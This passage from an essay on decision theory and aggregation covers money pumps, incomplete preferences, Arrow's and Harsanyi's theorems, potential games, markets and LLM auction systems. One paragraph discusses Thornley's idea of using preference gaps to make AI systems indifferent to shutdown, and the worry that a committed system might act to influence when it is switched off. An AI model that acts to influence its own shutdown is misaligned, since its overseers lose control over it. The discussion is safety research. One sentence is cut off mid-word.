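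The most awkward assumption is that John and David ignore future offers when they consider a swap, comparing only the new pizza with the old one, but consider all the offers to come when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the inconsistency and suggest that it could be realistic if something else, such as a designer, natural selection or machine training, shapes a short-sighted trader's preferences in advance. That may well happen, but then the pressure to complete the ranking acts on whatever shapes the trader, and only if the trader regularly meets offers of the right kind. For example, David would have no reason to sign if he and John were certain to start with anchovy.

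### Remembering what one turned down

A more far-sighted agent can avoid these losses without filling the gaps in its preferences. Thornley proposes that once an agent has turned down an option, it should never take anything it considers worse than that option. Someone who has swapped the egg and a dollar for the album will refuse to swap the album for the egg alone, because they have already turned down the egg with the dollar. They can follow this rule without deciding that the album is better than the egg.

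If agents know what offers are coming and have transitive preferences, this rule never makes them act against a preference. Suppose they gave up A to reach a choice between B and C, and the rule excludes B because it is worse than A. Taking C would go against a preference only if they preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and they would have kept A in the first place. Agents who do not know what offers are coming may still lose, but Thornley argues that we can then blame their ignorance rather than their preferences.

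Gustafsson's best attempt to money-pump an agent that has preference gaps shows what the rule achieves. The egg's owner learns that they will get these offers one after another.

1. Pay one dollar to keep the egg, and the offers end.
2. Pay two dollars to keep the egg, and the offers end.
3. Swap the egg for the album, and the offers end.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay a dollar as well, or keep the egg for nothing.

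Suppose the owner is cautious and has no rule about past offers. At the last step they might choose either the egg or the album minus a dollar, since they cannot rank the two. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting the album minus a dollar and could not lead to anything they prefer to the album, so they would accept the offer. The second step is then a choice between the egg minus two dollars and the album, and again they might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks getting the egg minus two dollars and could not lead to anything they prefer to the egg minus one dollar. So they accept the first offer and pay a dollar, although they could have kept the egg for free.

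The scheme fails against someone who follows Thornley's rule. If they have refused to pay one dollar, they will not pay two, and if they have refused the album, they will not take it with a one-dollar charge. They can safely refuse everything and keep the egg.

Gustafsson concedes that sticking to a plan in this way would defeat the pump if rationality required it, but denies that rationality does require it. By the last step, the free album is no longer on offer, so its loss is a sunk cost, and it is hard to see why it should still affect the choice. This is a reasonable point about what rationality requires, but it matters less to whether avoiding losses forces a complete ranking. The agent has no preference between the options at the last step, so it gives up nothing by letting the past decide, and sticking to the plan saves it a dollar whether or not rationality requires it.

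Thornley's rule addresses losses, but John and David's problem was a missed gain. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a rule that covers both. The agent considers whole plans and excludes any that is worse than another available plan. From the remaining plans, it then excludes any that was worse than an alternative it had earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when the agent is uncertain what will happen.

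Suppose a single agent has the same preference gaps as John and David. It has mushroom and knows that it can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The committee would veto the first swap, but Petersen's agent makes both because it sees that the whole plan leads from mushroom to something better. In the case with only one offer, the agent could adopt the contract's terms as its own plan, provided that it can roll a die. When the mushroom pizza arrives, it has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, so following the plan doesn't go against its preferences. John does prefer one to the other, so the committee needs a way to enforce the contract, while a single agent with gaps may only need to remember its plan.

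### Does the rule fill the gaps anyway?

In the discussion under Petersen's article, Wentworth argued that an agent like this fills the gaps in its preferences in practice, because it picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favoured that plan. This matters because Thornley hopes to use such gaps to make AI systems safe to switch off. A system with no preference between being switched off earlier and later should have no reason to use resources to influence which happens, but it might have a reason if it has effectively committed itself to one of them.

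Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But we cannot infer that it prefers hay, because it could have gone to the water, and might do so next time even if the bale were slightly bigger.

Filling can occur when unexpected options appear. Suppose the mule passes up a large bale for the bucket, and someone then offers it a small bale in exchange for the bucket. The mule cannot rank the small bale against the bucket, but it will refuse because the small bale is worse than the large one it passed up. Petersen proves that filling has a limit. If the agent can rank options within each kind, such as bales or buckets of various sizes, but not across kinds, its choice between the best options of each kind always remains open.

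Wentworth and Petersen are partly answering different questions. Wentworth asks how the system will behave once it has a plan, and Petersen asks which plans it was free to adopt. Petersen's point seems more important for whether there is a single ranking, because each of the mule's journeys fits some ranking, but its journeys over a month need not all fit the same one.

The rule requires the agent to keep track of what it has turned down, whereas an agent with a complete and transitive ranking is safe from the egg scheme without remembering anything. A system with little memory might therefore do better with a complete ranking, although neither Thornley nor Petersen examines how much memory the rule would take in a world with very many offers.

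### What a forced ranking would leave open

Losses can therefore push a system towards a single ranking, but only if it actually meets people or circumstances that exploit its inconsistency, and if something can change its preferences in response. The pressure is hard to escape if the system's preferences are circular. If the system instead leaves some options unranked, the pressure depends on whether it is unable to plan ahead and remember, or whether its parts can make binding agreements.

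Even a complete ranking may not be representable by a utility function of the usual kind. Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and either to sudden death, but who would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second bar. Their ranking can be complete and transitive, but it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, so no expected utility function represents it. Gustafsson admits there is only "almost a money-pump argument" against this person. They will pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk of death. That may be extravagant, but it is not a sure loss, because the money buys them a lower risk of death.

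Likewise, the hiring committee that considers teaching only to break ties has no common scale for comparing teaching with its other criteria. It still can't be led through a series of trades to a sure loss, because its ranking of candidates contains no cycles.

John and David don't need a common scale to fill the gaps in their ranking either. They get the figure of one third from how often each pizza turns up, without working out whether John dislikes anchovy more than David dislikes mushroom. If several contracts would benefit them both, they might have to make that comparison to choose a fair one. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi deals with such comparisons.

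The contract also doesn't turn John and David into one person. If David's die comes up the right way, the pair will act on a ranking that puts pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last, which is neither John's ranking nor David's. If John later comes to like anchovy, he will have to ask David to renegotiate, because there is no third party, "the pair", who can reconsider the ranking.

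## Combining several evaluators into one

John and David reached a joint ranking by making a contract. Groups more often use a fixed rule, such as majority voting, to turn their members' rankings into one. Suppose Maria joins John and David, and ranks mushroom first, anchovy second and pepperoni last. John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, John and Maria prefer mushroom to anchovy, and David and Maria prefer anchovy to pepperoni. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a circle, so a pizzeria could money-pump the group.

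The Marquis de Condorcet discovered cycles of this kind in 1785. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem is not limited to majority voting (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). He considered five conditions on a rule for combining rankings.

- The rule works whatever rankings the members have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
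- If every member prefers X to Y, the group prefers X to Y.
- The group's ranking of X against Y depends only on how the members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences the group always adopts, whatever the others prefer.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five if there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the second. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each member's ranking, fails the fourth. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, three voters rank four candidates, and B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the one voter who prefers A to B then moves B from second place to last, A beats B by 10 points to 9, even though no voter has changed their preference between A and B.

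Relaxing the conditions a little doesn't help much. Suppose the group is allowed to tie A with B and B with C, yet still prefer A to C. Allan Gibbard showed that every rule satisfying these relaxed conditions gives a veto to each member of some set, as in the committees that swap pizzas only by unanimous consent.

Members can escape Arrow's theorem by supplying more than a ranking. Suppose John calls pepperoni excellent, mushroom good and anchovy poor. David calls anchovy good, pepperoni acceptable and mushroom poor, and Maria calls mushroom excellent, anchovy acceptable and pepperoni poor. If the group goes by each pizza's middle grade, mushroom wins with "good" and the other two tie at "acceptable". This works only if all three mean the same thing by each grade. If their standards may differ in any way, the grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's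 theorem applies. Amartya Sen found the same limit for numerical utilities. Knowing how strongly each member prefers one option to another is not enough unless those strengths can be compared between members.

### Several values in one person

A single person can have the same problem. Suppose someone compares flats by rent, size and distance from work, and prefers whichever of two flats is better on at least two of these. If the three criteria rank the flats the way John, David and Maria rank the pizzas, the person's preferences will form a cycle. In 1954, Kenneth May used this idea to explain why people in experiments often had cyclical preferences when they compared options two at a time.

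The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that Arrow's theorem does not apply to someone weighing moral values. Voters can change their minds, so a voting rule has to work for any rankings they might have. A value such as kindness can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a person only needs a rule that works for the rankings their values actually give. This is a good reason to drop Arrow's first condition, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular rule will work for those rankings. The person choosing a flat still can't use the majority rule if their three criteria lead it to rank the flats in a circle.

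Values may also leave some options unranked, which can make the problem worse. In *Plural identities and preference formation*, Binder shows that under conditions close to Arrow's, one value determines both the person's preferences and the gaps in them, so the person cannot compare any options that this value leaves unranked. Binder avoids this by requiring some consistency among the values: if one value ranks X above Y and some value ranks Y above Z, at least one must rank X above Z. The person can then prefer one option to another whenever some value favours it and none opposes it, and their preferences will be transitive, though often incomplete.

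An individual may have an easier solution than a group, because they can try to decide how much extra rent a shorter journey is worth to them. If they can decide, they are comparing their criteria on a common scale, which Arrow thought impossible between different people. Walasek and Brown would doubt that people can always answer such questions.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi's theorem describes what a common scale for a group would have to look like. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, state it for a society whose members all maximise expected utility. If the society does so too, and is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, then its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs:

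U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

give or take a constant. The reasoning is short.

1. If two lotteries give every member the same expected utility, all the members are indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities.
2. A coin toss between two lotteries gives each member the average of the two expected utilities. It does the same for the group.
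3. A formula that turns the members' averages into the group's average in every such case has to multiply each member's utility by a fixed weight and add up the results.

If John's and David's utilities from the contract example are weighted equally, pepperoni totals 3, anchovy 2 and mushroom 1. Their contract gave the same ranking when David's die roll required him to allow the swap. If David's weight is more than twice John's, anchovy ranks first.

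The theorem does not determine the weights. Because the unit of each utility function is arbitrary, doubling all David's utilities and halving his weight would leave the group's choices unchanged. Choosing the weights means deciding how much David's liking for anchovy counts relative to John's dislike of it. The theorem also assumes that the group maximises expected utility. It shows what a coherent group must be like if it respects its members' unanimous preferences, but gives no reason to expect that people will become a coherent group.

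### When the members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's lotteries have agreed probabilities, whereas members of real groups often disagree about what will happen. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. For each of them, winning is worth 1, losing is worth −5 and calling off the duel is worth 0. Suppose that each is 90 per cent sure of winning. Each then expects

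0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4,

so both want to fight. But if p is the probability that the first gentleman wins, his expected payoff is 6p − 5 and his opponent's is 1 − 6p. The two always add up to −4. A group that weights the gentlemen equally and has a single belief about the winner must therefore refuse a duel that both of its members want. It could accept only if it gave one of them more than five times the other's weight and was also very confident that he would win, which comes close to letting him decide.

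Economists have proved that this is a general problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied groups that form their beliefs only from their members' beliefs and their values only from their members' values. They showed that if such a group adopts any belief all its members share, and never makes a choice when another would suit some members better and none worse, it must take its beliefs from a single member, a dictator. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1993) found that when members' beliefs or values are diverse enough, combining them in a way that respects unanimous preferences either requires some form of dictatorship or is impossible.

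Gilboa and colleagues respond that a group need not respect every unanimous preference. The gentlemen agree to fight only because they disagree about both who will win and who should win. Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the unanimity condition only to choices where all members agree on the relevant probabilities. They prove that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and that its probabilities must be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with weights that add up to one.

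This deals with the duel, but agreement on probabilities can also mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that people may hold different private information. Suppose a key is equally likely to be in any of four drawers. One friend has found the first and second empty, and another has found the first and third empty. Both now think the key has an even chance of being in the fourth, so both turn down a bet that costs 60 and pays 100 if it is there. Under the restricted condition, the group should also turn the bet down, although the friends could work out together that it is certain to win.

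Averaging beliefs also causes trouble when new information arrives. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021), the duel has three possible states: the first gentleman is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon. The two men assign these states the following probabilities.

| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
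| First gentleman | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Everyone then learns that the second gentleman has no better weapon. If the group updates its own beliefs, the remaining probabilities keep their five-to-one ratio and become 0.83 and 0.17. If the members update first and the group averages the results, it gets 0.72 and 0.28. With the utilities Dietrich uses, the group wants the duel in the first case but not in the second, so its decision depends on whether beliefs are averaged before or after updating.

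The discrepancy disappears if the group combines beliefs geometrically. For two members with equal weights, this means multiplying their probabilities for each state, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to one. Ruling out one state leaves the ratios between the others' probabilities unchanged. Dietrich proves that when there are at least three states, a group that updates correctly and meets a very weak unanimity condition must combine utilities by a weighted sum and beliefs by a weighted geometric average. A group whose members disagree about both facts and values can therefore be a fully rational agent, but it will sometimes overrule all of them. In Dietrich's example, the group rejects the duel before the news arrives, although both gentlemen want to fight.

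### Weights that follow the better predictor

Members who know they may be overruled might prefer an arrangement that each considers good, given their own beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, describe a robot that has to divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. They don't care what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

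If the robot halves the cake, each owner gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum cannot carry out the bet, because its choice doesn't depend on the colour. It gives Bob the cake if Alice has less than a third of the total weight, gives Alice the cake if she has more than two-thirds, and cuts the cake in half if her weight is in between.

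Critch and Russell prove that the robot has to change the weights as it learns. It multiplies each owner's initial weight by the probability that owner gave to what the robot has since observed, and it judges what is good for each owner using that owner's beliefs. If Alice and Bob start out equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90 per cent of the total, so she gets the cake. If the owners had the same beliefs, their relative weights would never change, and Harsanyi's fixed sum would apply.

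We can still describe the robot as a single agent that is unsure whether it lives in the world Alice believes in and should please her, or in the world Bob believes in and should please him. The owners' initial weights serve as its probabilities for the two worlds. Its later goals depend on what it has seen, so an observer who met it only after the red cake would think it worked mainly for Alice.

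This method would let the duel go ahead, since each gentleman expects to gain 0.4 by his own beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues' group would call it off. The first answer suits an agent that exists to serve its owners as they see things, and the second suits a group that needs its own view of what is likely to happen. The duel seems to me​ther

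## Local rules that jointly optimise one quantity

Someone has to choose a voting rule or a set of welfare weights and apply it to a group. Many systems have no such rule, and each part responds only to its own incentives. For example, drivers in a city each choose their own route, and traffic settles into fairly stable patterns. Sometimes a single quantity describes where such a system will settle, even though none of its parts is trying to change that quantity.

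### A quantity that no driver cares about

Suppose two drivers make the same journey every day and can each take one of two roads. Road A takes as many minutes as there are cars on it, so it takes 1 minute if one driver uses it and 2 minutes if both do. Road B always takes 2.5 minutes. Road A is faster whatever the other driver does, so both take it.

Their total cost is then 4, although it would be 3.5 if one of them took B. They do minimise a quantity called the potential, which is calculated by adding the cars to each road one at a time and summing each car's cost as it joins. With both cars on A, the first adds 1 and the second adds 2, so the potential is 3.

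| Arrangement | Cost to each driver | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 2 and 2 | 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| One on each road | 1 and 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 |
| Both on B | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 |

If the driver on B moves to A, the potential loses 2.5 and gains 2, so it falls by 0.5, which is exactly what that driver saves. The driver already on A is now worse off by 1, but the potential does not include this loss.

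A game is a potential game if it has a function that changes by the same amount as a player's own cost whenever that player alone changes their choice. In a congestion game, the cost of a road or other shared resource depends on how many players use it. Robert Rosenthal proved that every congestion game is a potential game, as *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) explains. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley later proved the converse, that every potential game has the same structure as some congestion game.

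If drivers switch one at a time, and only when it shortens their own travel time, every switch lowers the potential. The number of possible arrangements is finite, so the switching must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no driver can shorten their travel time by switching alone. The drivers are therefore an optimising system in Flint's sense, and if roadworks force one of them onto B for a day, that driver goes back to A afterwards. If drivers switch at the same time, they may never reach an equilibrium. For example, if the travel time on each road equals the number of cars on it, two drivers who start on A and switch together will meet again on B, and could go on like this for ever.

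Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, explains when a potential exists. He splits a game into component games, one for each set of players whose choices affect the payoffs in it. The original game has a potential exactly when those players have identical payoffs in every component. The drivers have a hidden common interest of this kind. Each driver's cost equals the potential minus 1 if the other driver is on A, or minus 2.5 if the other is on B. Neither driver can affect the amount subtracted in their own cost, so each chooses as if the potential were that cost. If one driver wanted company and the other wanted to be alone, they would keep switching roads in a cycle. No potential could exist, because a quantity can't fall at every step and still return to its starting value.

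The potential gives the pair a single ranking of the three arrangements, but the ranking is not a compromise between the drivers. No weighted sum of their costs with positive weights ranks "both on A" first. The sum would have to give the second driver at least twice the first driver's weight to rank "both on A" above sending the second driver to B, and give the first driver at least twice the second's to rank it above sending the first driver to B. Both drivers would rather toss a coin each morning to decide who takes B, which would give each an average cost of 1.75. But, like John and David with their pizza, they would need to make an agreement and keep it.

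A toll could change what the drivers minimise. Suppose the council charges each driver on A for the delay they cause to others, which is 1 when there are two cars. Joining the other driver on A now costs 3, so one of them stays on B. The potential now equals the total cost of travel, so the drivers minimise that total without caring about it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) relates such charges to a machine learning method that rewards each member of a team by how much worse the team would do without it. But somebody has to work out the toll, and that person is evaluating the system as a whole.

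### Prices and the market's weighted sum

Market prices also make people take account of one another, and usually no central authority sets these prices. When frost destroys a coffee crop, the price of coffee rises, and people who can easily do without it drink less, even if they never hear about the frost. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices let an economy use knowledge that is scattered among many people and that no central authority could collect.

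Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that the result maximises a single quantity. If markets are competitive and each extra unit of a good adds less to a person's utility than the one before, the equilibrium maximises some weighted sum of everyone's utilities. For example, suppose Ann and Ben have three loaves and three bottles of wine between them. Ann prefers bread and Ben prefers wine:

Ann's utility = 2 ln(bread) + ln(wine)

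Ben's utility = ln(bread) + 2 ln(wine)

If Ann and Ben each start with half of the bread and wine, Ann swaps half a bottle for half a loaf. She ends up with two loaves and one bottle, and Ben with one loaf and two bottles. This division maximises the sum of their utilities with equal weights. If Ann instead starts with three-quarters of the bread and wine, a loaf costs 1.4 times as much as a bottle, and she ends up with about 2.6 loaves and 1.8 bottles. That division maximises a sum in which her utility counts three times as much as Ben's.

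In a similar two-person example in *The Economy's Potential* (2022), a consumer's weight also equals their share of total income. More generally, the weight is the inverse of how much an extra pound would add to the person's utility. An extra pound usually adds less for the rich, so they get more weight, and the sum never favours taking from the rich to give to the poor. According to *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025), economists commonly use Negishi's weights in climate models that divide the world into regions. The weights prevent transfers between regions in the model, although transfers from rich regions to poor ones would increase an unweighted total. The weights are not a judgement about whose welfare matters, since nobody in Ann and Ben's market has decided that Ann matters three times as much as Ben.

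Whether the market maximises a weighted sum also depends on how an observer assigns numbers to people's preferences. *Yquilibrium* (2023) uses an example in which one person's utility is bread × √wine and the other's is √bread × wine. These formulas rank every combination of bread and wine just as Ann's and Ben's logarithms do, so the two would make the same trades. Starting from equal shares, each would end up with a utility of 2. Giving everything to one of them would raise that person's utility to about 5.2 and leave the other with 0. Whatever the weights, the weighted sum would be larger if the person with the greater weight got everything. So the market maximises a weighted sum of the logarithms but not of these utilities.

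In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved results that seem to conflict with Negishi's. Even if every consumer has consistent preferences, the total amounts they want to buy and sell can respond to prices in almost any way. *Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science* (2025) concludes that the standard assumptions don't guarantee that a market has only one equilibrium or that it will settle at one.

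Suppose Ann now insists on two loaves with every bottle, and Ben on two bottles with every loaf. Ann owns all the bread and Ben owns all the wine.

1. If a loaf and a bottle both cost 1, Ann and Ben together want three loaves and three bottles, which is exactly what they have.
2. If the price of a loaf rises to 2, Ann is richer. Together they now want 3.15 loaves and 2.7 bottles, so they want more bread when it is dearer.
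3. At the old prices, the second basket would have cost 5.85. They had 6 to spend and chose the first basket.
4. At the new prices, both baskets cost 9, and they choose the second.

A single shopper with a consistent ranking could not make both choices, because the first choice shows that they prefer the first basket. The market is also unstable. If the price of bread is slightly above equilibrium, people want more bread than there is, which pushes the price up further. The equilibrium still maximises the sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities, if suitable numbers are chosen to represent them, but the market is not an optimising system in Flint's sense because it doesn't return to equilibrium after a disturbance.

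Negishi's theorem is compatible with these later results because it concerns one equilibrium at a time, while they concern how demand changes when prices change. Price changes also make some people richer and others poorer. When bread doubles in price, Ann's share of total income rises from a half to two-thirds, so weights that fitted the old prices no longer fit. The weights depend on what people own at the start, but *The Economy's Potential* shows that the same starting possessions can allow several equilibria, each with its own weights, even though each set of weights has exactly one equilibrium.

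Ann and Ben also need to know what they like before they can trade. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a competitive market as "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine", because it only compares the bids, and the participants have to work out what to bid. A market made of people therefore explains how a group of evaluators can produce one pattern of choice, but not how evaluation could begin among parts that did not already evaluate anything.

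### Parts that buy and sell control

Researchers in machine learning have built markets with much simpler participants. In the 1980s, John Holland designed the "bucket brigade", in which condition-action rules bid for influence over what a system does. Eric Baum's later "Hayek Machine" enforced stricter property rights between the parts, as *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) recounts. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues proved in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that an auction can make the best joint behaviour an equilibrium among parts that pursue only their own profit.

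In the algorithm, each part can take one action, such as moving left, and uses a small neural network to set its bid.

1. All the parts bid for the right to act in the current situation.
2. The highest bidder wins, but pays only the second-highest bid.
3. The winner acts, which changes the situation.
4. The winner collects any reward for the action, and also receives the highest bid in the next auction, as if it were selling the new situation to the next winner.
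5. Each part adjusts its bidding to increase its own profit, which is the reward plus the next bid minus the price it paid.

Charging the winner the second-highest bid makes honest bidding the best policy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not how much it pays. Suppose acting is worth 0.8 to a part and its highest rival bids 0.6. Any bid above 0.6 wins at a price of 0.6, so the part gains nothing by understating the value. If the rival bids 0.9, the part could win only by overstating the value, and it would lose 0.1.

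The payments pass value back from the reward to the actions that led to it. In one experiment, the parts moved a marker along a row of six positions and earned 0.8 for reaching the last. The part that makes the final move can bid up to 0.8 without a loss. The part that moves the marker from the fourth position to the fifth receives that bid, so it can bid nearly as much for its own move, and so on back to the start. The bids therefore serve as a common scale for the system's possible actions, although no part has to calculate the total reward.

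However, the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest, so a part can bid far too much at no cost to itself and mislead the parts before it. Chang and colleagues solved this by including two copies of every part. The copies value each situation equally, so the top two bids match. It is then an equilibrium for every part to bid the total reward expected if it acts now and the system acts as well as possible afterwards. Without copies there can also be bad equilibria. If acting is worth 1 to one part and 2 to another, they might bid 100 and 0. The worse part wins and pays nothing, and the better one would have to pay 100 to displace it.

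In the experiment with six positions, the systems without copies failed to find the best route, and the best version with copies learned it fastest. In another task, the parts had to open a door and reach a green goal. When Chang and colleagues moved the reward to a blue goal, the market adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same actions. The proof guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that learning parts will reach it.

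Two groups built similar markets from language models in 2026. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), each agent keeps a fixed bid and pays it to the previous winner when it wins. Agents also pay rent. Rich agents produce altered copies of themselves, and new agents replace those that go bankrupt. On a mathematics test, a market of agents that could each write only short answers averaged 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent scored by a single unrestricted agent. The market's best run improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent.

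The market did better on questions about company finances, averaging 52.5 per cent against 45.0 for a single agent. When Qi and colleagues removed the auctions, the average fell only to 48.0. It fell to 33.5 when rich agents could no longer copy themselves, and to 26.0 when the market no longer learned from the failures of bankrupt agents. On this task, most of the improvement seems to have come from selecting and altering the agents rather than from how they competed to act.

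Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, object that identical copies would drive the winner's profit to zero, so nobody would have a reason to enter an agent in such a market. They tested less competitive markets, using simulated translators who could pass a text from language to language. With only one translator for each step, the market collapsed under both payment rules that needed no subsidy. A buyer without rivals paid almost nothing, so the translator before it could not cover its costs and went bankrupt, which left others without a buyer. With four competitors at each step, whose costs differed slightly, all bidding methods succeeded.

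Gemp and colleagues also built a market of agents that searched separate collections of documents to answer questions. The market succeeded on 73.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 48.4 per cent for a single agent using the same language model. A single agent using a larger model reached 78.8 per cent at about ten times the cost. The market's success rate was only 40 per cent when the agents learned to bid by a different method. A separate language model scored how relevant each agent was to the task, and the agents based their bids on those scores, so the market was not fully decentralised.

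All these systems also depend on a reward that the researchers chose. The auctions can give the parts a common scale they previously lacked, but the reward determines what that scale measures. In the example of the two drivers, nobody had to choose the potential, because it follows from the costs of the roads.

### Do groups minimise free energy?

Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, offers a more general reason to expect groups to pursue one quantity. According to the theory, any system that maintains itself in a changing environment behaves as if it were minimising its free energy,

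F = D − ln p(o).

Here p(o) is the probability of the system's observation under its model of the world, and D measures how far its beliefs are from the best ones it could draw from that observation. A system can reduce D by revising its beliefs. It can also act so that it observes what its model predicts. The theory treats goals as a kind of expectation, so a hungry animal "expects" to be near food and moves until it is. Supporters apply this at every scale, so that cells, people and groups of people would each minimise their own free energy.

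In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) simulated two agents on a ring of 60 cells. Neither knew where it was, and each had to find food using a chemical sensor, which was good in one agent and very poor in the other. Each agent had a private target, and the two also shared one. The researchers ran four versions of the model 180 times each.

- In the basic version, the agents ignored each other, and the agent with the good sensor did better.
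- When the weaker agent could infer its own position from its partner's movements, it improved, but the group's free energy did not seem to fall.
- When both agents gave up their private targets, the group's free energy fell, although the weaker agent was slower to find food than in the second version.
- With both changes, the agents and the group all did well.

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that collective intelligence can emerge from the agents' interactions without outside incentives, but their simulations give this little support. The researchers assigned the shared target themselves and made the agents drop their private ones. They also calculated the group's free energy from how close the agents came to the food, so it was bound to fall when all the agents headed for it. The group as a whole never acted on anything, because the model doesn't define any actions for it.

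Agents with conflicting goals are a harder test. In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025) simulated agents that played the same games repeatedly. Each agent chose actions to minimise its own expected free energy, a score that is lower when the agent expects better payoffs or expects to learn more. The researchers added up the agents' scores to get a group total.

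In the game of Chicken, a player does best by standing firm while everyone else gives way. Each agent tried to minimise its own score, but this did not necessarily minimise the group's total, which fell with two players and rose with three. The three-player group always settled with one player standing firm and two giving way.

The agents also played Stag Hunt, in which players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who tries it without enough help gets the worst payoff. When any two of the three players could catch the stag, all three cooperated in all 50 trials. When it took all three, they never cooperated if they came straight from Chicken, but they moved towards cooperation if they played the easier version in between. Full cooperation was possible in both cases, and whether the group reached it depended on what the players had learned to expect from one another.

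These results don't directly refute Kaufmann and colleagues, because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured a different quantity. A supporter of the theory could try to define the group's free energy differently, so that it does fall in three-player Chicken. But we would learn little from a quantity chosen after seeing what the group does, just as we learn little from a utility function constructed to fit a system's past choices. Rosenthal's potential avoids this problem, because anyone who knows how each road's travel time depends on traffic can calculate it before the drivers set off.

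## How natural selection makes organisms with one overall goal

The machine-learning markets depended on a reward that researchers had chosen, but natural selection has no reward and nobody to choose one. Traits that help organisms leave more offspring become more common when the offspring inherit them. Yet biologists routinely describe the animals this process has produced as if each had a single goal. They say that swallows fly south to escape the cold, and that rats kill malformed pups to avoid wasting resources on them. In both cases the overall goal is supposed to be leaving as many surviving offspring as possible.

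Okasha points out that such descriptions explain why a behaviour evolved, not what the animal is thinking. Worker honeybees, for example, eat eggs that other workers have laid. A biologist may say that a worker wants the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead, but Okasha thinks that the bee doesn't really want anything and that hormones control its behaviour. The description therefore doesn't imply a common scale or a single subject. All of an animal's traits could help it to reproduce even if nothing in its body measured how well it was doing.

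Biologists could avoid talking about goals by giving each trait a function. A stag's antlers can have a function, but a goal belongs to the whole stag. Calling an organism an agent therefore adds an assumption, which Okasha calls unity of purpose, that its traits serve the single end of reproductive success.

### Bodies that serve two ends

Okasha describes three cases in which this unity partly breaks down. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm carrying a Y. Normally about half of a male's offspring inherit his X, but these males father only daughters, who all inherit it. This gives the chromosome an advantage even though the fly makes far fewer working sperm. Most of the fly's traits, such as its mating behaviour, still help it to reproduce, but destroying the Y-carrying sperm benefits only the chromosome.

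An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there with its jaws. This makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, and the fluke has to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. The rest of the time it forages like an uninfected ant, so the ant behaves as if it had two incompatible goals.

Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a female mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. Suppose she has eight pups, four of them carriers, and six would normally survive, three of them carriers. If she kills the four non-carriers and the extra milk saves all the carriers, four pups survive. That is one more carrier than would normally survive, but two fewer pups overall. A biologist could explain why this gene would spread, but not by saying what the mouse is trying to achieve.

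Okasha claims that an agent needs unity of purpose. This is a conceptual claim, so it would hold even if every animal were as divided as the infected ant. Biologists would then have to describe animals in terms of functions rather than as agents. How well real organisms suppress such conflict is an empirical question.

### One way into the next generation

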